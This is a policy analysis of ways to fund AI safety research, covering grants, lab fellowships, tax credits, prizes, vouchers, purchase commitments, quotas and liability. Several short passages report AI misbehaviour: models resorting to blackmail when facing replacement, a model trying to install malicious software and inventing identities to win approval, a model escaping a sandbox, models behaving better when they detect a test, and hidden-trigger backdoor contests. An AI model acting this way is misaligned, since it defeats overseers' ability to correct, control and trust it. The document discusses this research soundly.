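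The plan would have to explain how the Academy will determine whether grantees achieved the outcomes they promised. This is sensible when a team has agreed to build a tool, but it fits research less well. A team that promises a way to detect deception and convincingly shows that the method fails has missed its goal but still learned something valuable. A better test for research would be whether the team did the work competently and reported what it found.

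LegiScan's *US HB6402* shows no action on the bill since it was referred to a committee on the day Kiley introduced it, and AIP's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* lists no co-sponsors. A nearly identical bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 6088* (2023), had one co-sponsor and failed. Unless the current bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Kiley or someone else would have to reintroduce it. Even so, grants have had a sponsor in Congress, unlike the tax credit for company safety research.

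### Private funders

Philanthropic funding is now much larger than these public programmes. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, nearly ten times the Alignment Project's first round.

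Philanthropy can also move faster than government. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation, while a Challenge Fund applicant can wait 12 weeks just to learn whether AISI wants a full proposal. But two people's judgement is a weak check on large sums, and a field that depends on one grantmaker will tend to adopt that grantmaker's views.

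Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. Resolution works on rigorous methods for alignment and wants to put them on a more equal footing with research inside the labs. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. These conditions concern whether Resolution can spend the money well, not what it finds, which is probably right for research this uncertain.

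Schmidt Sciences, another private funder, ran a 2026 call for research on predicting and controlling the risks of frontier systems, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. But money may no longer be the main constraint, since Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, larger grants will partly just raise pay for the same researchers, which is the best reason to fund training as well as projects.

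### Paying for a person

A project grant pays for a piece of work, which the funder can later compare with the plan, while a fellowship pays for several months of a person's time and training from an experienced researcher. The fellowship programme chooses the person before the project. Anthropic, for instance, does not require its fellows to have a doctorate or published papers, and its researchers pitch project ideas to them after they join.

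The table compares three fellowships as MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) advertise them. MATS is a non-profit that trains researchers in AI alignment, security and governance.

| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 4 months | nearly 5 months |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week | monthly, amount not announced |
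| Computing | $8,000 a month | about $15,000 a month | credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Mentors | from several labs and non-profits | from Anthropic | from OpenAI |

Computing costs about as much as researchers' pay, or more. An Anthropic fellow receives a stipend of roughly $67,000 over four months and up to $60,000 in computing. The total is about a fifth of the average Alignment Project grant.

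Fellows are usually expected to produce a paper, but the more lasting result is a new researcher. A fellow whose experiment fails has still learned how to run one, which makes a fellowship less risky than a grant in that respect. The added risk is that fellows can take their training anywhere, including to a team that makes models more capable. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems alongside the safety track, so some fellows may start close to capability research.

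Governments sometimes require service in return for funding. Students on NSF's CyberAICorps scholarships must work in an AI or cybersecurity role in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted (MeriTalk, *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*, 2026). None of the three fellowships advertises a similar requirement, such as a period in independent research.

Anthropic's fellowship began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since had more than 200 fellows. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. The fellowship is evidently a good way for Anthropic to recruit, among other things, but these figures don't show what the fellows would have done without it, since it admits people who were already promising.

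### Money from the companies under study

The most common objection to calling this research independent is that AI companies help fund it. OpenAI's $7.5 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. The AI Safety Fund, which has made grants from just over $10 million, is a joint effort of AI developers and philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

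The companies also pay for policy research. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for 14 organisations. One of them, the Tax Foundation, will study how governments should raise revenue as AI spreads. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that question.

Researchers who hope for another grant or a job from a company may avoid questions it would dislike. This is a greater danger than the company editing their papers, and an auditor would not detect it. Some critics also see these programmes as publicity. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing is awkward, but a programme with mentors and office space must have been planned before that day.

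Defenders reply that what matters is who chooses the projects. OpenAI states that its gift to the Alignment Project did not influence selection and only paid for more of the proposals AISI had already vetted. This is believable because the selection process existed before OpenAI joined. But the project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic was a backer from the start. It would be better to let companies contribute money without scoring applications.

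This reply does not work for the companies' own fellowships, where company staff propose the projects. The published work is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from different labs, including Anthropic's, sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The result was unflattering to Anthropic, although a finding that implicates the whole industry does less harm to any one company than a finding about its product alone.

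Philanthropy does not fully solve the problem either. Resolution expects a wave of new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's public share sale. Donors whose wealth comes from AI shares may not take orders from any company but could still lose money if one does badly.

Taxpayers' money has no such link, which is a stronger argument for public grants than their size. But politicians can interfere with it. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports that NSF, under the Trump administration, sought to cancel funds it had already awarded and to ban grants on some subjects. Governments also rely on the companies. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* reports that Britain's new biosecurity effort will draw on up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is spending on its laboratory.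 Having several funders with different interests is probably the practical protection, because a researcher who offends one can go to another.

### Working without the strongest models

Outside researchers also lack access to the strongest systems. OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and the paid services available to any customer. Customers can query a model but cannot examine its internal workings or test it before release.

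New dangers may appear first in unreleased models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that AISI's staff, who test models before release, saw Anthropic's Mythos try to install malicious software and invent identities to get people to approve its actions. A researcher limited to public models would have learned of this only later.

There is a gap in computing too. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the Alignment Project launched with £5 million in cloud credits. That is about £80,000 per project. If Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety throughout the first half of 2026, it spent about $356 million, roughly fifty times the £5 million total.

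For many questions, none of this is a serious handicap. The economists studying incentives don't need a secret model. Anthropic's fellows discovered without one that a model can pass on a preference, such as a fondness for owls, to another model of the same origin through lists of unrelated numbers. Outsiders can directly examine and retrain open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on them. Outsiders can also use strong public models as assistants. Resolution is betting that such models can now speed up theoretical alignment research, where researchers can often check an answer without access to a lab.

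Work on the newest systems does need access, and governments have some. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, against roughly £66 million for AISI, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But these arrangements cover government testers, while the grant schemes advertise money, computing credits and expert advice. A funded team that needs an unreleased model would presumably still have to ask the company that made it.

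## The case for paying only for verified results

Tax credits and grants pay for research whether or not it finds anything useful. Some economists and AI policy writers would rather funders paid only after an independent check has confirmed a result. The funder would then not have to audit payrolls or guess which team will succeed. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, see not having to guess as an important advantage, because researchers know more about their own projects than a funder does.

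### A tax credit for buyers

In AI Frontiers, Arbel proposes a tax credit for businesses and individuals who subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate. Arbel's example is a credit of 10% per token, the small chunk of text by which developers bill. Certifiers would look for qualities that customers do not fully pay for, such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and update the requirements once or twice a year.

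Suppose two developers, North and South, each sell 10 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for $100 million each in revenue. The table shows what happens if neither changes its price and no customers switch.

| Who has a certificate | Customers' cost at North, per million tokens | Customers' cost at South, per million tokens | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 | $10 | nothing |
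| North only | $9 | $10 | $10 million |
| Both | $9 | $9 | $20 million |

When only North has a certificate, it can keep its price and take customers from South. Or it can raise its price to $11.11, and its customers will still pay $10 after the credit. The higher price brings in another $11.1 million a year for the same service, so North should be willing to spend up to about that much a year on the safety work the certificate requires. South has to cut its price, lose customers or earn a certificate too.

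Once both developers have certificates, neither has a price advantage. Each still has a reason to keep its certificate, because without it, its service would cost customers 11% more than its rival's. But neither gains by doing more than the certificate requires, and the Treasury now pays a tenth of the bill for nearly all AI use. Lower prices also increase AI sales, so some of the money helps developers grow.

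At today's revenues this would be expensive. If all of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 had earned the credit, the Treasury would have given up $1.7 billion in three months. The actual cost would be lower, because many customers are abroad or owe no US tax. But it would probably still far exceed the roughly $89 million that a 25% credit on Anthropic's safety computing would have cost for half a year.

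The buyer credit would reach loss-making developers such as OpenAI, because many of their customers owe tax. But a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines buys nothing from the developer, so it would get no credit. A certificate for services on sale also would not cover a lab's unreleased models, such as the one that escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

### What happened with energy labels

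Arbel models the buyer credit on US incentives for energy-efficient products. Arbel writes that Korean appliance makers, Japanese car makers and Chinese solar manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify, although US law could not have ordered them to.

*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) gives more detailed evidence on refrigerators with Energy Star, the US government's efficiency label. Manufacturers clustered their models at the legal minimum and the Energy Star requirement, and few models exceeded the Energy Star requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency raised that requirement from 10% better than the legal minimum to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. It usually gave a year's notice, and manufacturers brought out new models in time. Labelled refrigerators sold for between 1% and 6% more than others, well below the 10% that Arbel suggests for AI.

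So a modest reward can change what companies build, but they do only enough to meet the requirement. Houde adds that manufacturers may hold back improvements to persuade the regulator to set an easier requirement next time. An AI developer could do the same, and it would know much more than the certifier about what is possible. Some shoppers also paid more for the label than they could expect to save on electricity. Business customers might take a certificate as a reason to stop checking for themselves.

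GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) shows how easily a company could get the Energy Star label dishonestly. GAO, which investigates government programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fake products. Energy Star approved 15 of them, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that it approved within 30 minutes. A fake refrigerator and heat pump qualified for tax credits and state rebates, and real companies asked to buy products from two of the fake manufacturers.

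Energy Star relied mostly on manufacturers' own figures and required independent verification for only four of the 20 products in GAO's test. The check worked for two of those four because the programme itself had chosen the firm that would do it. GAO tested only whether a false claim could get through, so the results do not show how many real products were mislabelled. There were some real cases, though. In January 2010, for example, the appliance maker Haier settled with the Energy Department over four freezer models that may have used more electricity than it had reported. Energy Star brought in independent testing later that year, but according to Houde some manufacturers could still submit their own lists.

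Electricity use is a single number that any competent laboratory can measure. Resistance to deception, which Arbel also wants certified, has no such meter.

### Preference in government purchasing

A government can also reward safety when it buys AI for itself. An agency that scores bids out of 100 might give a certified service five extra points, which would decide only close contests, or it might refuse to consider uncertified services. The government needs no new budget for this, since it was going to buy the software anyway. A 2005 law similarly requires federal agencies, with narrow exceptions, to buy Energy Star products or others that the Energy Department has designated as efficient.

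Arbel would put this preference in an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that demonstrate leadership in safety. Members would also get faster security clearances, government data for safety research and simpler regulatory compliance. Simpler compliance needs care, because if it means fewer checks on a company's next model, it would reduce the safety that the charter is meant to reward.

California has taken a step in this direction. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes an order of 30 March 2026 that gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents the aim as ensuring that vendors have policies to prevent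 misuse. But vendors would attest to and explain their own policies, which is how Energy Star worked when GAO tested it.

Buyers may also want something other than safety. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* reports that the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. California's order lets the state's chief information security officer bypass such federal designations, so one government could favour a company for the same policy that another holds against it. The federal government's general purchasing agency is also drafting an AI contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version gives preference to models from US companies and drops an earlier demand for a licence to use a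 contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose." A developer whose safety policy forbids some uses could have lost business under that earlier draft.

### Prizes, bounties and vouchers

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works best when nobody can tell in advance who will win and anyone can check the winning answer. A small contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had both features. It offered $50,000 to people who could work out a hidden trigger in an open-weight model. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer at once. A bounty of this kind could stay open permanently, with a fixed payment for each result.

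Prizes can attract far more money than they pay out. Teams spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize. DARPA paid no prize money in 2004, when no driverless car finished its desert race. It doubled the prize to $2 million, and a Stanford team won it the next year.

Paying only for verified results gives competitors little reason to share what they learn, so several teams may repeat the same failed experiment. Delaney suggests paying for partial results on condition that teams publish them, and adding grants for teams that cannot pay for the work up front. Delaney also argues that a donor whose investments are growing fast does better to pay later, but this holds only if the donor's money grows faster than the competitor's. If both expect to double their money in a year, a competitor will value $1 million next year at $500,000 today, so the donor gains nothing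 by waiting.

Rehse and Valet (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose that the European Union offer a series of prizes. The EU would set milestones, such as a given level of factual accuracy when a user asks for facts, and pay a fixed amount to the first developer to reach each one. Other developers could still compete for the next milestone. A model would also have to perform well in general, since a model that produces nothing would be safe but useless.

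To set the payment, the organisers would ask each developer how small a reward it would compete for and how much it would pay for advanced chips. Each developer would then have to buy chips at the price named by another that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be matched with one that valued chips more highly, and would overpay. However, there are only a few frontier developers, and Rehse and Valet acknowledge that participants might collude.

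The reward need not be cash. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools. The evidence for medals is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an estimate that the Baldrige award for quality brought benefits of about $820 for every dollar it cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate. Arbel also mentions a federal scheme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about half the industry average, but workplaces have to be safe to qualify, so much of the gap must have existed before they joined.

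Medicine has the best evidence on rewards for a finished product. US law already gave drugs for rare diseases a period of market exclusivity, but that was worth little for drugs that treat diseases of the poor. Grabowski, in *Increasing R&D incentives for neglected diseases*, suggested measures including guaranteed purchases and a transferable right to faster review of another drug, both of which governments later tried.

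Congress created the priority review voucher in 2007. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a company's product for a listed tropical disease, the company gets a voucher that cuts the FDA's target for reviewing another product from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Gilead paid $290 million for one and used it on Biktarvy, an HIV drug whose sales reached $10.4 billion in 2022, or about $3.5 billion for every four months, the time a voucher takes off the target. Voucher prices later settled near $100 million.

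*Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four studies of whether the voucher led to more research and concluded that a large effect was unlikely, though a small one was possible. The most careful of the four, *The impact of the priority review voucher on research and development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022), compared clinical trials for eligible and ineligible diseases before and after the voucher was introduced, using the US registry and registries elsewhere. The effect was positive but too small to distinguish from chance. *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (Kerr, Henry and Miller, 2018) found an increase, concentrated in malaria and tuberculosis, but did not account for the Gates Foundation's spending on tropical diseases, which grew around the same time.

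Vouchers have had individual successes. Johnson & Johnson's drug division was under internal pressure to drop bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, and the drug's supporters used the expected value of a voucher to keep it going. Arbel hopes a lab's safety staff would use a financial incentive in the same way. But other vouchers went to old drugs. The World Health Organization and its partners had developed miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, and India approved it in 2002. A Canadian company registered it in the United States in 2014, and its successor sold the voucher for $125 million, but patients' access to the drug did not improve.

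No one had cheated, since the law required only a US approval, which the FDA had verified, and did not require the drug to be new. An AI prize could fail in the same way if a lab entered a method it had been using for years. The rules would need to exclude earlier work, which would bring back some of the record-keeping that paying for results was supposed to avoid.

### Promising to buy in advance

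In an advance purchase commitment, a funder contracts to buy a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes in quantity, if it meets a specification. A prize normally rewards the first success, but a purchase commitment also pays the winner to produce and deliver the product.

The largest test was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised a share of this supply for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, earned the same share of the fund, paid as a supplement on its first doses. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the supply, which entitled each to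 $225 million. The fund was tied to supply because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, report an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The comparison covers only one other vaccine, but the difference is large.

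The results for research were much weaker. The final evaluation published by Gavi found that the commitment had increased supply and uptake, but found no evidence that it had sped up the development of new vaccines. This is not surprising, because a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed and vaccines for poorer countries were in late trials. Gavi's countries also faced serious shortages in the first three or four years, and there was little price competition because the third manufacturer entered the market late.

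Critics argued that the scheme paid the companies too much. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) called for a close review of the model before others copied it. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying at $2.90. But they calculate that, on their assumptions, $3.50 was the better offer if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2.

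For AI, this is good evidence for buying safety tools that nearly work, but weak evidence for paying people to invent new ones. Delaney's best candidate is a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them, so that inspectors could verify a limit on training. A funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices at a set price. The British government has made this type of commitment for AI hardware, though not for safety. Its *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million to buy novel chips from start-ups and other British firms.

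### Writing the specification

A funder can require a vaccine to protect against named strains or a refrigerator to use less electricity, but nobody can yet describe a safe AI system so exactly. Delaney, who favours prizes, is pessimistic about writing a technical prize for alignment. Developers might pass the test without achieving its purpose. In an example from Rehse and Valet, a funder measures safety by whether a model avoids certain words, and developers train it to express the same harmful content in other words. GAO notes that appliance makers could use computer controls to distort energy tests. An AI model that can detect that it is being tested might behave better during the test, even if nobody at the company planned this.

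Expert judges could replace a fixed test. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that pays out only when a diverse panel agrees, with great confidence, that someone has solved alignment. But judging takes experts' time, and competitors may learn to please the panel. A single distant prize would also do little for the many smaller advances needed along the way.

Supporters of paying for results therefore propose starting with narrow targets that a funder can test. Besides hardware, Delaney suggests a contest in which teams use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that the organisers have trained to misbehave. To win, a team would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, since a funder could run such a contest now. But contestants will work on whatever the rules reward,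 as *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* warns, and a prize may draw researchers away from more important questions that are harder to score. A prize tied to a particular method could also become irrelevant within a year. Delaney notes that interpretability researchers have already lost interest in one leading technique.

Contests to find a hidden trigger are among the easiest to judge, because the organisers planted the trigger. But a method that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, and nobody has a list of those to check results against.

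## The case against subsidies: requirements, charges and market demand

Tax credits, grants and prizes all use public or charitable money to reduce risks that AI companies create. Some opponents want the companies to bear that cost, through spending requirements, taxes or penalties. Others think that neither subsidies nor these measures are necessary, because customers, insurers and courts already punish companies for unsafe products.

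### A third of the research budget

The simplest way to make companies pay for safety work is to require them to spend a set amount. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known AI researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

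The third would cover more than safety research in the strict sense. The paper's list includes ways to test whether a model would use its dangerous abilities, and defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues also warned that technical work might not solve the problems in time, and that governments would then need "extreme governance measures" to stop competing companies from cutting corners.

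No frontier developer appears to have adopted the target. Anthropic reported 6% of research compute, less than a fifth of the target. A third of Anthropic's spending on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have been almost $2 billion. Legislators have not taken up the idea either. None of the bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* in September 2026 sets a share of spending.

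A binding requirement would cost the Treasury almost nothing, and a required share of research spending, unlike a baseline in dollars, would keep up with the industry's growth. But it would give labs a strong incentive to relabel other research as safety. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research, of which $6 million goes to safety. To reach a third honestly, it could add $41 million of safety research or cut its other research from $94 million to $12 million. Or it could relabel $27.3 million of existing work. If the lab sees no value in the extra safety research, relabeling saves it $41 million. Under a 25% credit on all safety spending, the same relabeling would earn it only $6.8 million.

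Governments could instead set requirements for the product and let companies decide what to spend. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for this in *The AI Trilemma*, an interview the Council published in June 2026. He wants a federal authority to test every frontier model before release and block the dangerous ones, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The FRONTIER Act would go less far, providing for outside audits and a power to halt development in an emergency. Unlike a spending quota, either approach would give companies a reason to do safety research that works, but only if the tests are good.

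### Taxes on AI companies

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups ideas for taxing AI by what they would tax: data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and capital more generally. It argues that preferential tax treatment helps fund the AI boom, and that the boom contributes little to public revenue in return.

Very few of these taxes have much to do with safety. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans by progressives in Congress to tax tokens or the energy that data centres use, mainly to redistribute wealth. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Customers would pay the same tax whether their developer was careful or reckless, so the tax would give developers no new reason to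 be careful.

A tax on the computing power used for training comes closer, because it would slow the work that produces more capable models. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* counts this as a defect, though people who want a slower race would call it the purpose. But safety research needs computing power too, so the tax would have to exempt it, and tax officials would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

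Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much larger. Under his bill of June 2026, AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Tesla and Dell among the companies it would reach. (The headline is wrong about the month. Sanders expects a fund of $7 trillion to pay out 5% a year, which comes to roughly $1,000 per person per year.)

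This bill does include a safety measure. A public commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought bad for the country, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. But the article adds that taxpayers would then depend on the companies' success. A commission that delayed a risky but profitable model would cut everyone's annual payment.

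Faivre and Cen argue that an AI tax has to match the harm it is meant to address. By that standard, a token tax is a reasonable response to lost jobs but a poor response to unsafe models.

### Penalties and clawbacks

As Narotzki describes them, the escalating penalties in Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft would include a tax surcharge on developers for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. A developer would also have to repay any safety incentives it had received if its system later failed badly.

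The 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel keeps the draft's repayment of credits but drops its separate surcharge. Suppose two labs cause identical blackouts, and only one has claimed safety credits, worth $100 million. Under the draft, both would pay the surcharge, and the lab with safety credits would also repay them. If the later scheme took back only safety credits, that lab would lose $100 million and the other would lose nothing. A better clawback would include the ordinary research credit, which both labs could have earned.

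Repayment is also small next to the possible damage. A 25% credit on Anthropic's safety compute would be worth roughly $180 million a year at early 2026 spending levels, or $1.8 billion over ten years. Losing that would be a large penalty for a blackout, but it would hardly matter in a disaster that cost hundreds of billions. If the threat of repayment worked, no developer would repay anything, and the public research that repayments are supposed to fund would get no money.

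Eyal-Cohen and Arbel now say that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". They probably dropped the surcharge because it fits badly with that claim and with the fear that it would bind only American firms. Narotzki's review had also warned that companies might lobby for weak standards or move abroad to avoid the penalties.

### Do customers already pay for safety?

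The history of seat belts, which Arbel tells in AI Frontiers, offers evidence both for and against relying on the market. In 1956 Ford offered belts for an extra $9 and marketed its cars on safety, but it gained no advantage. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his company "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design, and it built one of the world's best-known car brands on its reputation for safety. Even so, three-point belts took decades to become universal, and US law required belts in new cars well before that. Seat belts also protect the person who buys the car, and customers have less reason to pay for protecting strangers.

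*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how far demand from business customers would lead an AI provider to invest in safety. The provider supplies its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice, which costs the agency money or damages its reputation. Safety training reduces these accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to do on the AI that all the agencies use. Each agency then bargains over its fee, adds safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell.

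An agency's cost per sale is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}}, \qquad N = k + n^{\rho}$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the cost of accidents, and β is how quickly training removes them. *N* is the total safety training behind the agency's chatbot, which combines the agency's own training, *k*, with the provider's, *n*. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training is less useful to a travel agency than training on its own customers' questions.

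An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so competition pushes agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. With five agencies selling very similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs that halve when training doubles, the formulas give about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise combined profits.

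That is about 9% more than the amount that maximises "market welfare", the sum of the travellers' benefit from the service and the companies' profits. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to travellers, so it doesn't follow that they get too much safety. When training can remove most accidents, counting that harm raises the ideal amount.

The provider has weaker incentives because it bears none of the accident costs and gains from a safer model only by charging more for it. If it charges by subscription and bargaining splits the gains evenly, it receives half of what its extra training saves the agencies. With ρ at 0.5, it then does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gladly pay for more, but each bargains alone and none will pay for a benefit its rivals share.

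### What audits, fines and subsidies do in Tsoy's model

Tsoy's strongest result against a tax credit is that subsidising the provider may not make the product safer. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 30, so the agency adds 70. If a credit leads the provider to supply 50, the agency cuts its own training to 50, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before. The subsidy saves money, because the provider's training serves all the agencies at once. But it makes the product safer only if the agencies have already stopped doing safety training. Until then, subsidising the agencies works better.

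Audits follow a similar pattern. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot changes nothing if the agencies already exceed it. A higher standard makes the chatbot safer but raises costs, and if it is too strict, agencies may give up on AI. An audit of the provider's model makes the provider train more and the agencies train less, and an extreme standard could drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents raise safety and lower profits. Subsidies can raise both but need public money, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of it by taxing the same companies.

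Liability may improve safety less than one would expect. If the law moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability raises safety investment when training can prevent most accidents, but otherwise the extra cost may shrink the business so much that investment falls.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one provider and one business customer and find that weak rules can reduce safety. Strong standards for both companies can leave both better off, since each can then rely on the other to do its share. Tsoy finds no such backfire and attributes the difference to the simpler cost assumptions and lack of competing customers in Laufer et al.'s model. Regulators could not safely treat either result as a forecast.

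Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers errors that become rarer with more training data, such as insults and bad advice, which lose a travel agency its customers. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have dealt with the agency or the provider, and neither company would have had an earlier drop in sales as a warning. So the market argument is fairly strong for everyday reliability, which needs little subsidy, and weak for the research that most advocates of subsidies want.

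### Insurance

Insurers could in principle fill the gap, because a company that insures a lab wants to avoid paying claims and so may inspect the lab, insist on safeguards and charge more for risky behaviour. But insurance also makes the lab less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when the insurer's supervision outweighs that carelessness. Trout finds that regulation by insurance has the least potential for small risks and faulty products, where customers and courts already discipline companies, and the most for catastrophes that harm third parties.

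But insurers usually exclude catastrophes, and a lab has little reason to insure against damage far beyond what it could pay. Trout therefore proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only. Labs could not meet it through an insurer they own outright, and the rules would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. In practice the proposal is a charge on risk, which the insurer sets and the lab pays before anything has gone wrong, so it is a weak argument for leaving safety to the market.

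### Charging and paying at once

A government could also combine a charge with a credit, so that labs that spend little on safety research help fund those that spend more. Suppose every large developer pays 2% of its research spending and gets back 25% of what it spends on verified safety research. Two labs, East and West, each spend $1 billion on research.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending on safety | 4% | 12% |
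| Charge | $20 million | $20 million |
| Credit | $10 million | $30 million |
| Result | pays $10 million | receives $10 million |

The Treasury breaks even. If either lab moves $1 million from capability to safety research, it gains $250,000, as it would under an ordinary 25% credit. A lab that spends 8% on safety also breaks even.

The charge also helps with labs that make no profit. OpenAI probably owes no income tax that an ordinary credit could reduce, but it would owe this charge, so it could use the credit immediately, up to the amount of the charge. Only labs above 8% would need a cash payment.

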